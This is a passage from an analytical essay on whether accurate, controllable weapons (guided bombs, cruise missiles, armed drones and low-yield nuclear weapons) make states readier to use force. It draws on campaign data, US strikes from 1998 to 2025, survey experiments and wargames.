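If Tannenwald is right, better control should make little difference to whether states use nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum say her explanation rests on the "nuclear-ness" of the weapons, which a small nuclear bomb shares with a large one. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a practical reason for drawing the line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. Everyone can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon, but any limit on yield would be arbitrary, and states would argue about it.

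Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, gives more of the credit to officials. Armed forces had regularly reused new weapons in later wars, so American policymakers had to break with precedent to keep the atomic bomb out of use. Between 1945 and 1950 the Truman administration treated the bomb as unlike any other weapon and, as Pauly notes, refused to let military planners control it. Nitze, whose arguments later inspired supporters of limited nuclear options, helped establish the tradition of non-use. A tradition built for practical reasons may be more fragile than a moral taboo, because later officials may find practical reasons to abandon it.

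The best reply to both accounts is that the horror of nuclear weapons helps sustain the norm against using them, and greater control reduces that horror. Reddie and Goldblum describe the fear that people will come to see nuclear use as tolerable if it no longer means indiscriminate destruction. Critics can draw on Lieber and Press, who favour keeping accurate low-yield weapons. They argue that accurate delivery now allows nuclear strikes that create "virtually no radioactive fallout", and that nuclear use no longer has to mean mass slaughter. Leaders who believed them would have one less reason to respect the taboo, though Schelling's clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons would remain. Chemical and biological weapons are also subject to strong norms, but poor control may help explain why armies have so rarely used them.

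### Where the three views disagree

The disagreements are about several questions of fact. The answers below are what each view predicts in its simplest form, but many writers combine the views.

| Question | If control increases use | If control deters | If politics decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a leader with a more controllable weapon become readier to fire it? | Yes, even over small stakes | Yes, but mainly in reply to an attack | Hardly, if the aims stay the same |
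| Do opponents provoke that leader less often? | Not by enough to cancel the extra attacks | Yes, by more than enough | Only if their own aims or fears change |
| Do the new weapons replace older ones? | Partly, but total attacks rise | Often, and total attacks fall | Mostly, and total attacks follow the number of crises |
| What happens after a limited strike? | The other side often strikes back and the conflict grows | The other side often stops | It depends on what each side is fighting for |
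| Does the nuclear taboo protect against small, accurate weapons? | Less and less, as they seem more acceptable | Perhaps, but a believable threat is safer than relying on it | Yes, as long as people see all nuclear weapons as one category |

Researchers have a better chance of answering the first three questions by studying guided bombs and drones, because states have used these weapons many times. They still have to compare similar crises.

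An outside observer cannot distinguish successful nuclear deterrence from a lack of any wish to attack. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* concludes that "we don't really know" why there has never been a thermonuclear war. Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* treats the effect of accurate low-yield weapons on deterrence as a question strategists still need to debate. The deterrence view is especially hard to test because its supporters can count every year without an attack as a success. Evidence would count against it if opponents challenged a state just as often after it acquired limited options, or if a leader used such an option first, against an enemy who had not attacked.

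## How often guided bombs, missiles and drones have been used

American aircraft began dropping laser-guided bombs on North Vietnam in 1968. Since then the United States has used precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that can correct their course in flight) in large wars, brief punitive raids and long campaigns of targeted killing. No other country has such a long public record of using them, so most of the evidence on whether accuracy leads to more attacks comes from American decisions.

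### How guidance works and what it replaced

A laser-guided bomb uses a sensor in its nose to steer towards the reflection of a laser that someone points at the target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) reports that with the first model, a second aircraft had to circle the target and hold the beam on it for the roughly 30 seconds that the bomb took to fall. Cloud, smoke or haze could hide the laser spot, a problem that the JDAM kit solved with satellite guidance.

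A cruise missile is a small, uncrewed jet that flies itself into its target. The American Tomahawk, which ships and submarines fire, originally navigated by measuring the terrain below with radar and matching it to a stored map. Planners usually needed days to prepare a route, until a later version added satellite navigation. An armed drone is flown by satellite link by a crew on the ground, often in Nevada, who watch the target through the drone's cameras and can fire a laser-guided missile.

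According to Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, an air force needed 9,070 unguided 2,000-pound bombs for a 90 percent chance of hitting an 18-by-30-metre target in the Second World War, 1,100 in Korea and 176 in Vietnam. The number fell because better aircraft and bombsights reduced the circular error probable (CEP) from about 1,000 metres to about 120. Guided bombs further reduced the number needed. Destroying a German power plant with two hits had once taken 108 bombers and 648 bombs, and Hallion writes that one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could do the same in the 1991 Gulf War.

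Hallion is an enthusiast for these weapons, and his comparison shows them at their best. By his own figures, NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia used an average of 2.8 guided weapons for each aim point destroyed, compared with 6.6 unguided bombs. The two types were probably used against different kinds of target, but in that campaign each guided weapon replaced two or three unguided bombs rather than hundreds.

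### A larger share of fewer bombs

Laser-guided bombs worked well almost immediately. More than half of the 76 that American crews dropped in the 1968 trials hit their targets directly. In May 1972, four flights of aircraft used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, where the United States had lost dozens of aircraft over the previous seven years. Yet the US Air Force did not make guided bombs central to its plans until 1991. Watts, a former Air Force pilot, attributes the delay to the bombs' limitations in bad weather and to a culture that prized a pilot's skill at dive bombing.

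For almost two decades after Vietnam, American presidents could have ordered accurate air strikes but seldom did, which is hard to explain if accuracy alone makes leaders readier to attack. The best-known exception is the raid on Libya in April 1986, in which the United States lost a bomber and its crew of two.

The guided share of American air munitions rose quickly after the 1991 Gulf War. Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, puts it at under 8 percent in that war. Laser-guided bombs made up only 4.3 percent of the tonnage, but Hallion reports that they did about three quarters of the serious damage to Iraq's strategic and operational targets. Early in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, officials said that nearly all American strikes used guided bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve ‘Smart’ Bombs*. The share then fell because the campaign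 ran down the stocks of guided weapons. Aviation Week's *Precision* gives a guided share of 35 percent for the whole campaign. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided munitions.

| Campaign | Bombs and missiles | Guided share | Source for the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | over 225,000 | under 8% | Watts |
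| Bosnia, 1995 | 1,026 | 69% | Hallion |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 23,000 | 35% | Aviation Week |
| Afghanistan, opening phase, 2001 | about 8,000 | about 60% | Aviation Week |
| Iraq, 2003 | 29,199 | 68% | U.S. Air Force |

In the two wars against Iraq, guided bombs mostly replaced unguided ones. Between the first war and the second, the number of guided weapons used rose only from about 17,000 to about 20,000, while the number of unguided bombs fell from more than 210,000 to fewer than 10,000. The total fell by almost 90 percent, even though the second war had the larger aim of overthrowing the Iraqi government.

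Accuracy changed which targets commanders chose within a war. For the 1991 Gulf War, planners originally assigned many of the important targets around Baghdad to aircraft with unguided bombs. They reassigned most of these targets to stealth aircraft and cruise missiles after concluding that the original plan would risk too many crews and, for the electricity grid, do too much damage to civilian life. On the first day, 18 Tomahawk missiles scattered carbon fibres over transformer yards to cut the power without wrecking the generators. Watts thinks nobody could have attempted this without guided weapons.

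Accurate weapons could also lead to restraint when a strike killed civilians. Later in the same war, American aircraft hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners considered a command post, and killed several hundred civilians sheltering inside. The political reaction stopped the strategic bombing of the city for ten days.

### Counting the attacks

Guided bombs can make up a larger share of the bombs dropped without leaders attacking more often, so a better measure is the number of separate occasions on which a government used force. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* describes a data set of almost 400 American military interventions since 1776. Half took place between 1950 and 2019, and over a quarter after the Cold War. This is roughly 2.4 interventions a year from 1950 to 1990 and 3.4 a year from 1991 to 2019, an increase of about 40 percent. However, the data set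 covers many kinds of intervention, including some in which accurate weapons played no part.

*Between Threats and War*, by Zenko, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examines a narrower set of 36 limited American operations over about 20 years. Such operations use just enough force to deal with a particular problem, with as few military and civilian deaths as possible. Zenko writes that they have increased since the end of the Cold War. The 36 operations achieved just over half of their military objectives but less than 6 percent of their political ones. If presidents kept ordering strikes with that record, the low risk of an attack probably mattered more to them than the chance of political success.

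Cruise missiles fit this description well. American forces first fired conventional ones in combat in January 1991. Between the Gulf War and the Kosovo campaign they used them on six more occasions, according to Watts's table:

| Date | Target | Long-range cruise missiles fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1993 | Iraq | 45 |
| Mid-1993 | Iraq | 23 |
| September 1995 | Bosnian Serb forces | 13 |
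| September 1996 | Iraq | 44 |
| August 1998 | Afghanistan and Sudan | 79 |
| December 1998 | Iraq | 415 |

Six occasions in eight years is a marked increase from the 1980s, but four of them were against Iraq. The United States had just fought Iraq, was patrolling its airspace and was in a long dispute with its government over weapons inspections. Much of the increase may therefore reflect the continuing conflict with Iraq.

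These strikes help separate the effects of accuracy and crew safety from the effect of price. A Tomahawk cost about $2 million, roughly 75 times as much as a bomb with a JDAM kit. Presidents still chose it for small punitive attacks, so low price does not explain their decisions to strike. The absence of a crew is harder to rule out as an explanation, since the missiles were both accurate and uncrewed. In December 1998, however, cruise missiles made up only about 41 percent of the guided weapons used against Iraq. Crewed aircraft delivered the rest, so President Clinton was willing to risk pilots on that occasion.

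### The strikes of August 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, American ships and submarines fired cruise missiles at training camps near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. These strikes are unusually well documented because the 9/11 Commission later read the classified records and interviewed the officials involved.

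The commission reported that by early July the military had drawn up a plan to fire Tomahawks, which are accurate and uncrewed, at al-Qaeda's camps, but Clinton did not attack until after the embassy bombings a month later. The day after the bombings, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told senior officials that Osama bin Laden was expected at a meeting near Khost, and they soon agreed to strike it with cruise missiles. In his public address, Clinton justified the attack by saying that al-Qaeda was responsible for the bombings, had attacked Americans before, was planning more attacks and had tried to obtain chemical weapons.

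Accuracy probably mattered less at Khost than at Khartoum. The CIA described the camp at Khost as a military site far from any town, so a less accurate weapon would have endangered few civilians. Cruise missiles were attractive there because they could reach a landlocked country without risking a crew. The Khartoum factory was in a capital city, and a president could hardly have bombarded it with weapons that might land a kilometre away, especially as the evidence linking it to chemical weapons was disputed. With cruder weapons, Clinton would probably still have retaliated in some form, as President Reagan did against Libya, but he probably would not have attacked the factory.

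Having accurate missiles did not lead Clinton to strike at every opportunity. In December 1998, intelligence indicated that bin Laden would spend the night at the governor's residence in Kandahar. Clinton's advisers decided against recommending an attack, partly because they doubted the report and partly because they feared that even missiles that hit the building would kill or injure many bystanders, since the blast would extend beyond it.

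### Drone campaigns

American defence planners discussed arming drones as early as 1975. Engineers began work on fitting missiles to the Predator drone before September 2001, but the United States did not use an armed drone in combat until after al-Qaeda's attacks that month. The attacks gave the government a new enemy to use the weapon against.

The longest series of yearly figures is for Pakistan. Cato Unbound considers the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, compiled from press, government and first-hand reports, the most comprehensive available. The Bureau's totals are approximately as follows:

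| Year | Drone strikes in Pakistan |
| --- | --- |
| 2004–2007 | 11 in all |
| 2008 | 38 |
| 2009 | 54 |
| 2010 | 128 |
| 2011 | 75 |
| 2012 | 50 |
| 2013 | 27 |
| 2014 | 25 |
| 2015 | 13 |
| 2016 | 3 |

Other counts differ a little. The Washington Post reported 239 strikes from 2009 to the end of 2011, according to Cato Unbound, while the Bureau's figures for those years add up to 257.

Drones made this kind of campaign possible, but their accuracy cannot explain why the number of strikes more than tripled between 2008 and 2010 and then fell sharply. Critics of drones would predict the rise, but drones were no less accurate in 2016, when strikes had almost stopped. Over the same period, the US government both loosened and tightened its policy. In 2008, President Bush stopped waiting for Pakistan's approval before each strike. In November 2011, strikes paused because relations between the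 two governments had broken down. Later, al-Qaeda's presence in the area shrank and most American troops left Afghanistan.

In Yemen and Somalia, too, changes of president and of rules affected the number of strikes much more than any change in the aircraft. The United States carried out a single drone strike in Yemen in 2002 and began a sustained campaign there several years later. The American military counted more than 120 air strikes in Yemen in 2017 and 36 in 2018. In Somalia it counted 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. These counts include some strikes by crewed aircraft. Strikes increased in 2017 after the Trump administration loosened the rules for them in parts of both countries. Under President Biden, strikes in Somalia fell to about a dozen a year, and after Trump returned to office they rose above 100 in 2025.

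The choice of targets in Pakistan is better evidence that drones lowered the threshold for use. If attacking becomes easier, the additional attacks should be over smaller stakes. Cato Unbound cites a study by the New America Foundation, a think tank, which found that fewer than 13 percent of the strikes were aimed at al-Qaeda. Of at least 1,400 militants killed, only 38 were identified as leaders of al-Qaeda or the Taliban. A president probably would not have sent commandos across the border hundreds of times to attack lower-ranking militants. However, many Taliban fighters in Pakistan were crossing into Afghanistan to fight American troops, which gave the United States another reason to attack them.

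The Air Force's decision not to produce the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System suggests that human control itself made armed drones more acceptable. This small flying weapon was designed to search an area of up to 100 square kilometres, then identify and destroy a target without human approval. Like the Predator, it was designed to be accurate and put no pilot at risk. Watts writes that the Air Force decided against producing it because of qualms about losing human oversight while it was in flight. The Air Force did buy large numbers of Predators, which had a person in charge of each shot.

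### What else changed

Guided bombs proved effective in the Gulf War in 1991, the same year the Soviet Union collapsed. Before then, an American attack on a Soviet-backed country could have drawn in another nuclear power, a danger that was much smaller afterwards. Zenko's 36 operations all come from the later period, according to *Between Threats and War*, a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, so they cannot show how often presidents with the same weapons would have attacked while the Soviet Union existed. Presidents ordered few such attacks between Vietnam and 1991, which suggests that the Soviet Union deterred them, although the Air Force's neglect of guided bombs could explain part of the difference.

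The United States has also used these weapons mostly against militarily weaker opponents. Watts observed in 2013 that American forces had never faced an enemy with comparable guided weapons and sensors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition flew more than 41,000 sorties and lost one fixed-wing aircraft to enemy fire. A leader who expects so little resistance may order an attack with almost any weapon. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but its government tacitly accepted the drone strikes for years, so those strikes do not show that accuracy makes leaders willing to attack a strong state against its will.

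Pilot safety is difficult to separate from accuracy because guided bombs provide both. By 1991 a modern aircraft flying low could place an unguided bomb within about 10 metres of its target. But Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles made low flying too dangerous, so crews bombed from above 4,500 metres, where unguided bombs could miss by nearly 50 metres even if the pilot made no mistakes. Laser guidance restored the accuracy while keeping aircraft out of range of the guns. A president in 1991 might therefore have valued guided bombs for protecting Iraqi civilians, American pilots or both.

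Some decisions to use force would probably have been the same with cruder weapons. More than nine tenths of the munitions used in the Gulf War were unguided, and the coalition was fighting to reverse the conquest of Kuwait. It is hard to imagine any US president leaving al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan alone after the attacks of September 2001. The 2003 invasion of Iraq involved about 467,000 deployed personnel. A government willing to commit that many did not depend on accurate bombs, although the expectation of a quick and fairly clean victory may have made it easier to win support for the war.

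Bosnia and Kosovo are harder to judge. Hallion argues that accurate weapons gave NATO's leaders an option in Bosnia that they would not have considered two decades earlier. In support of his argument, 98 percent of the munitions that US forces used there were guided. But America's allies dropped 306 unguided bombs and only 86 guided ones in the same campaign, so several European governments were willing to take part with older weapons. In Kosovo, the United States used guided weapons almost exclusively at first, but the campaign later relied heavily on unguided bombs. Accuracy may have made that war easier to start, but NATO continued it even after most of the bombs it was dropping were unguided.

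The strongest evidence that accuracy made use more likely comes from small attacks in or near cities, such as the one on the Khartoum factory, and campaigns against individuals, such as the one in Pakistan. In those campaigns, drones' ability to circle for hours and the absence of a pilot who could be captured also contributed. Lin-Greenberg found that the absence of a pilot mattered long before drones carried weapons. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge the loss when communist states shot down its reconnaissance drones, but it often protested or threatened force when they shot down crewed aircraft.

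### The attack on Iran's nuclear sites

Early on 22 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound guided bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at a third site, near Isfahan. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain. American commanders said crews aimed several bombs in succession down each of two ventilation shafts, which would have been impossible with unguided bombs.

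President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end the nuclear threat it posed. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stressed that the operation had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people, presenting its accuracy as a reason to regard it as limited. Neither statement shows that accuracy persuaded Trump to order the attack, since officials have an obvious interest in describing any attack as careful.

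Still, this decision probably did depend on guided weapons. Without them, the conventional alternatives were a ground raid or repeated bombing that might never have reached the underground halls. Either would have involved much more effort and risk, with a smaller chance of success. The decision did not depend on keeping pilots out of danger, because each bomber carried a crew of two on a round trip of about 37 hours. But Israel had been attacking Iran for nine days and had destroyed many of its air defences, so the crews faced a much weaker opponent. Iran had operated enrichment plants for many years, and American presidents had possessed the bomb designed for such sites for more than a decade without using it.

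## What surveys and wargames show about drones and precise strikes

Researchers can describe the same imaginary crisis to two randomly assigned groups of people and change only the weapon. A difference in the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must then come from that change. Ordinary polls are less useful. In 13 polls from 2012 and 2013 that Walsh and Schulzke list, 53 to 83 percent of Americans supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists, but those figures do not show how many of the same people would have supported a strike by any aircraft.

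Most experiments on conventional weapons compare drones with soldiers or crewed aircraft, so they mainly measure the effect of keeping the attacker's own people out of danger. Only a few isolate the effect of precision.

### Public support for drone strikes

For their 2015 monograph, Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and had one of four purposes, such as fighting terrorists or stopping mass killings. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The drone versions stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

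Participants preferred drones to ground troops whatever the purpose, and to piloted aircraft for every purpose except humanitarian intervention. The differences were small, less than one step on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval. Walsh and Schulzke doubted that such a shift would make wars much more common. Elected officials decide whether to fight, and slightly lower approval may not deter those who are determined to. Extra support would matter most if the public were almost evenly divided.

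This reasoning is more convincing for wars than for single strikes, such as those in Pakistan, which voters may hardly notice.

For their 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being the defense secretary and to choose between two proposed attacks, five times. They randomly varied six features of each attack: the weapon, the target, the objective, the chance of success, the likelihood of civilian casualties and international opinion. Respondents again preferred drones to ground troops, but they did not prefer drone strikes to missile strikes by aircraft with a crew of two. Because respondents were told the chance of success and the danger to civilians separately, Walsh and Schulzke attribute the preference for drones mainly to the safety of American personnel. *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, similarly finds that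 people see drones as less risky than ground forces and are more willing to support force for that reason.

However, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground forces would be in particular danger. Someone who reads about a planned drone strike may therefore imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about ground troops, even if the rest of the story is identical. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the word "drone" itself creates the difference.

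McDonald and Walsh ran three new experiments based on the earlier design. They led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops, so participants could not infer anything about the enemy or the danger from the choice. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

The result is a serious challenge to the earlier finding, and Walsh worked on both studies. Drones may still affect public opinion in practice, because real governments choose their weapons for a reason. Voters who hear about a drone strike may assume that troops would have been in great danger, and support the strike because of that. The new design also implies that the government would have attacked with one weapon or the other, while critics of drones worry most about attacks that a government would not have made without drones.

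For CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked a representative sample of 2,148 Americans whether they would prefer a strike by drones, by crewed aircraft, by either or by neither. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58 percent chose drones, compared with 23 percent when the enemy could not threaten pilots. The share who wanted no strike at all did not change significantly, so danger to pilots changed which aircraft people wanted much more than whether they wanted an attack.

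When the objective had little value to national security, respondents tended to oppose strikes by either kind of aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that drones make the public willing to attack over small stakes, although governments seldom tell voters that a target is unimportant. Schneider and Macdonald also asked about real adversaries, such as the Islamic State and China, and estimated that the preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by 10 to 15 percent.

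Until recently, most such research used American respondents. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) reports four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, which differ in the threats they face and their readiness to use force. Respondents considered how their own government should retaliate for a fictional terrorist attack. In all three countries they preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, but their support fell when the researchers raised ethical and moral concerns. Telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the view that people like drones because they protect soldiers, but respondents may already have known that drones have no crew. The surveys also provide little evidence about wars of choice, since the government in the story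 was responding to an attack.

### Presidents, officials and experts

Some researchers have studied the leaders who order strikes rather than the public. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) examined Presidents Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They measured each president's attitude to risk by coding the verbs he used. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they explain that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush accepted more risk and was readier to use crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

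Two presidents are a very small sample, and their presidencies differed in more than attitudes to risk. In Pakistan, for instance, the rise in strikes began in Bush's last year. Obama may simply have used drones where Bush would have sent pilots, but a cautious president is also the kind most likely to have held back without drones.

Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more technologically advanced forces. They argue that such forces reduce risk and give civilian leaders more control over an operation and over how it looks to voters. This is one of the few findings that relate to control in a broad sense and not just to the absence of a crew. However, the data cover only operations that presidents had already decided to carry out, so the finding concerns how they fought, not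 whether they chose to fight.

In CNAS's *Weird Birds* (2018), Loren DeJonge Schulman, who worked at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council staff under Obama, writes that senior civilian officials regularly suggested sending drones, though they normally leave the choice of equipment to the armed forces. A proposal from one of them to move a particular fighter jet or commando team would seem odd. She attributes the difference partly to the drones' novelty and reputation, and partly to their having "offered options where previously there were none", or none so simple. Her account supports the view that drones suit situations in which leaders would otherwise have done nothing, but it is one official's recollection and covers both armed and unarmed drones.

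The largest survey of experts is CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, from 2016. CNAS questioned 656 people, nearly half of whom had served in the military, about a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. Half answered questions about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The experts were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into the disputed area, where the aircraft had a 50 percent chance of being shot down. They were also more willing to shoot down the other country's drones, but less willing to escalate after losing a drone of their own.

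CNAS put the same questions to 259 members of the American public. Of these, 72 percent approved of shooting down an opponent's drone, and 45 percent approved if the aircraft had a crew. After losing a drone, 23 percent would have shot down the opponent's next aircraft, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft. Among 263 people in India, whether the aircraft had a crew made a significant difference only to the decision to send it. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to border clashes because of the dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir. None of these samples, including the experts CNAS recruited through email, the web and social media, represents the people who make such decisions.

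### More incidents, milder responses

Lin-Greenberg has developed the CNAS pattern into a theory he calls remote-controlled restraint. He accepts that states send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew. But he argues that states retaliate less when they lose a drone, for two reasons. The loss seems less serious, so leaders feel less need to weaken the opponent's forces to prevent another attack. It also causes less anger, and anger makes people more willing to take risks for revenge.

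Russia's different responses to the two Turkish shootdowns of 2015 fit the theory, but the crewed jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost in quick succession, which could have made its leaders less patient. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

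Lin-Greenberg compared responses to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft by running seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team of three to five had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

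None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile site, and another chose aircraft hangars to avoid killing people.

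Only seven teams played, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams had recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. In a separate survey of 158 American military officers, respondents also favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived. However, the games had no opposing team, so they did not test whether a mild response would encourage Katunia to shoot down more aircraft. Elected leaders, who must consider voters, might also respond differently from soldiers.

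Lin-Greenberg extended the research in a 2025 book. According to Alnajar's review in the Journal of Peace Research, the book's main thesis is that drones produce "more but milder conflicts". Its evidence includes the wargames, seven survey experiments, and case studies of American reconnaissance in the Cold War and Israeli air strikes. In one survey, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed jet. Opponents may shoot at drones more often if doing so provokes less retaliation.

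Alnajar mainly criticizes Lin-Greenberg for never adding up the two effects to work out whether total violence rises or falls. Lin-Greenberg's evidence covers individual incidents, but he suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports, a suggestion that depends on knowing how drones affect whole conflicts. His systematic case studies also end in May 2022, so they leave out Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones.

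The American public's answers to CNAS give a rough estimate of escalation risk if the share of people who approve of an action equals the chance that a government would take it. A drone sent into disputed airspace would have a 72 percent chance of being shot down and, if shot down, a 23 percent chance of causing escalation, or about 17 percent overall. For a crewed aircraft, the figures are 45 and 64 percent, or about 29 percent overall. A government would have to send drones about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft before the total number of escalations rose. But shootdowns would increase by 60 percent if drones replaced crewed aircraft on the same number of flights.

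The numbers are only illustrative, because approval in a survey is not really a probability. More importantly, the calculation, like the wargames, covers only how the country that loses an aircraft reacts. When a drone kills people on the ground, their government or allies may want revenge whether or not the aircraft had a pilot. Remote-controlled restraint therefore applies much better to reconnaissance flights than to strikes.

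### Precision and tolerance for civilian deaths

Lin-Greenberg's wargames did not test precision, because the aircraft that Katunia shot down carried no weapons. Surveys about drone strikes are harder to interpret, since people may assume that a drone is also more accurate. In Schneider and Macdonald's survey, 60 percent of respondents wrongly believed that drones are both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes. Yet when civilians were near the target, 25 percent chose crewed aircraft and 16 percent chose drones. It was the only scenario in which respondents preferred crewed aircraft. Some may have doubted the accuracy of drones, or feared that drone crews would take more risks with civilians' lives.

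The experiment in which respondents played the defense secretary gives better evidence, although Walsh and Schulzke did not describe any weapon in it as precise. A high likelihood of civilian casualties reduced support for an attack by more than the use of ground troops did. A moderate or high chance of success also had a larger effect than the choice between drones and troops. Precise weapons are meant to make success more likely and kill fewer civilians. If people believe they do, precision could raise support for an attack by more than removing the crew does.

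Precision can also make people less forgiving of civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke tested this in their 2018 book, reasoning that people judge a bad outcome against what they expected. Participants in an online experiment read about a planned attack with a low, moderate or high risk to civilians, then learned that it had killed some. Those who had expected a precise strike felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families, and were less satisfied with the attack, even though the outcome was the same in every version.

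Walsh and Schulzke also compared precise drone strikes with equally precise strikes by crewed aircraft, which separates the effect of having no crew from the effect of precision. Participants supported both kinds of strike about equally and expected similar numbers of civilian deaths, but they were willing to pay more compensation to victims' families after a drone strike. People may feel they owe more to the foreigners an attack kills when it puts no Americans in danger.

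A second experiment tested whether people also object before an attack if planners do not fully use a drone's precision. Some participants read that the military could watch a group of insurgents in Yemen and was confident of striking when no civilians were near. Others read that it could not be sure that everyone it killed would be a fighter. The second group was less willing to support the strike. The risk to civilians affected support more than whether the insurgents had attacked the United States or only planned attacks in Yemen. Telling participants that the strike would violate international law reduced support further, but telling them that it might do so had no consistent effect. In real disputes about drone strikes, it is usually uncertain whether the strike is illegal, so legal objections may restrain governments less than the experiment suggests.

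Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a newer experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Public concern about accuracy therefore does not seem to be limited to Americans or to counterterrorism.

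Whether precision reduces a leader's political risk depends on how much more strongly the public reacts when a precise weapon kills civilians than when a less precise one does. If a precise weapon cut the chance that a strike kills civilians from 40 to 10 percent, the public would have to react four times as strongly to each such strike for the leader's expected political damage to stay the same. Walsh and Schulzke found a stronger reaction, but they did not measure it in votes or approval ratings, so it is unclear whether it is close to four times as strong. A leader who overestimates a weapon's precision may also give little thought to that reaction until a strike has killed civilians.

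## Accurate low-yield nuclear weapons and the dispute over their use

When guided bombs replaced unguided ones, air forces needed fewer bombs for each target. With nuclear weapons, better accuracy lets designers make each explosion smaller. Since the 1950s, Americans have argued about whether smaller nuclear weapons deter attacks or tempt a president to use them.

### How accuracy replaces yield

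A nuclear explosion can crush a missile silo or bunker only within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. This radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so eight times the yield merely doubles it. The chance that a weapon lands close enough depends on the square of the lethal radius divided by the CEP, as it does for guided bombs. Effectiveness against a hardened target therefore varies roughly as

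yield^(2/3) / CEP².

Doubling the yield raises this number by about 59 percent, while halving the CEP quadruples it. A designer who halves the CEP can therefore cut the yield to one eighth without lowering this number. For example, a 50-kiloton weapon with a CEP of 50 metres has a value of 50^(2/3)/50², or about 0.0054, the same as a 400-kiloton weapon with a CEP of 100 metres.

The B61-12 bomb brought a larger gain in accuracy over its predecessors. Kristensen's *General Confirms Enhanced Targeting Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* reports that older American nuclear bombs usually landed within 110 to 170 metres of the aim point in tests, and puts the new bomb's CEP at about 30 metres. By the rule above, going from 110 metres to 30 allows a yield about 49 times smaller, so roughly 7 kilotons could achieve the same effect as 360.

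Against an underground target, a bomb must usually explode at the surface and dig a crater. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that a small, well-built underground structure suffers severe damage if it lies within 1.25 times the crater's radius. For a 50-kiloton explosion, that radius is about 30 metres in hard dry rock and 68 metres in wet soil. Putting his figures into the formula for hits gives these chances of severe damage from one bomb:

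| Ground | Bomb must land within | CEP of 100 metres | CEP of 30 metres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard dry rock | 37.5 metres | 9% | 66% |
| Wet soil | 85 metres | 39% | over 99% |

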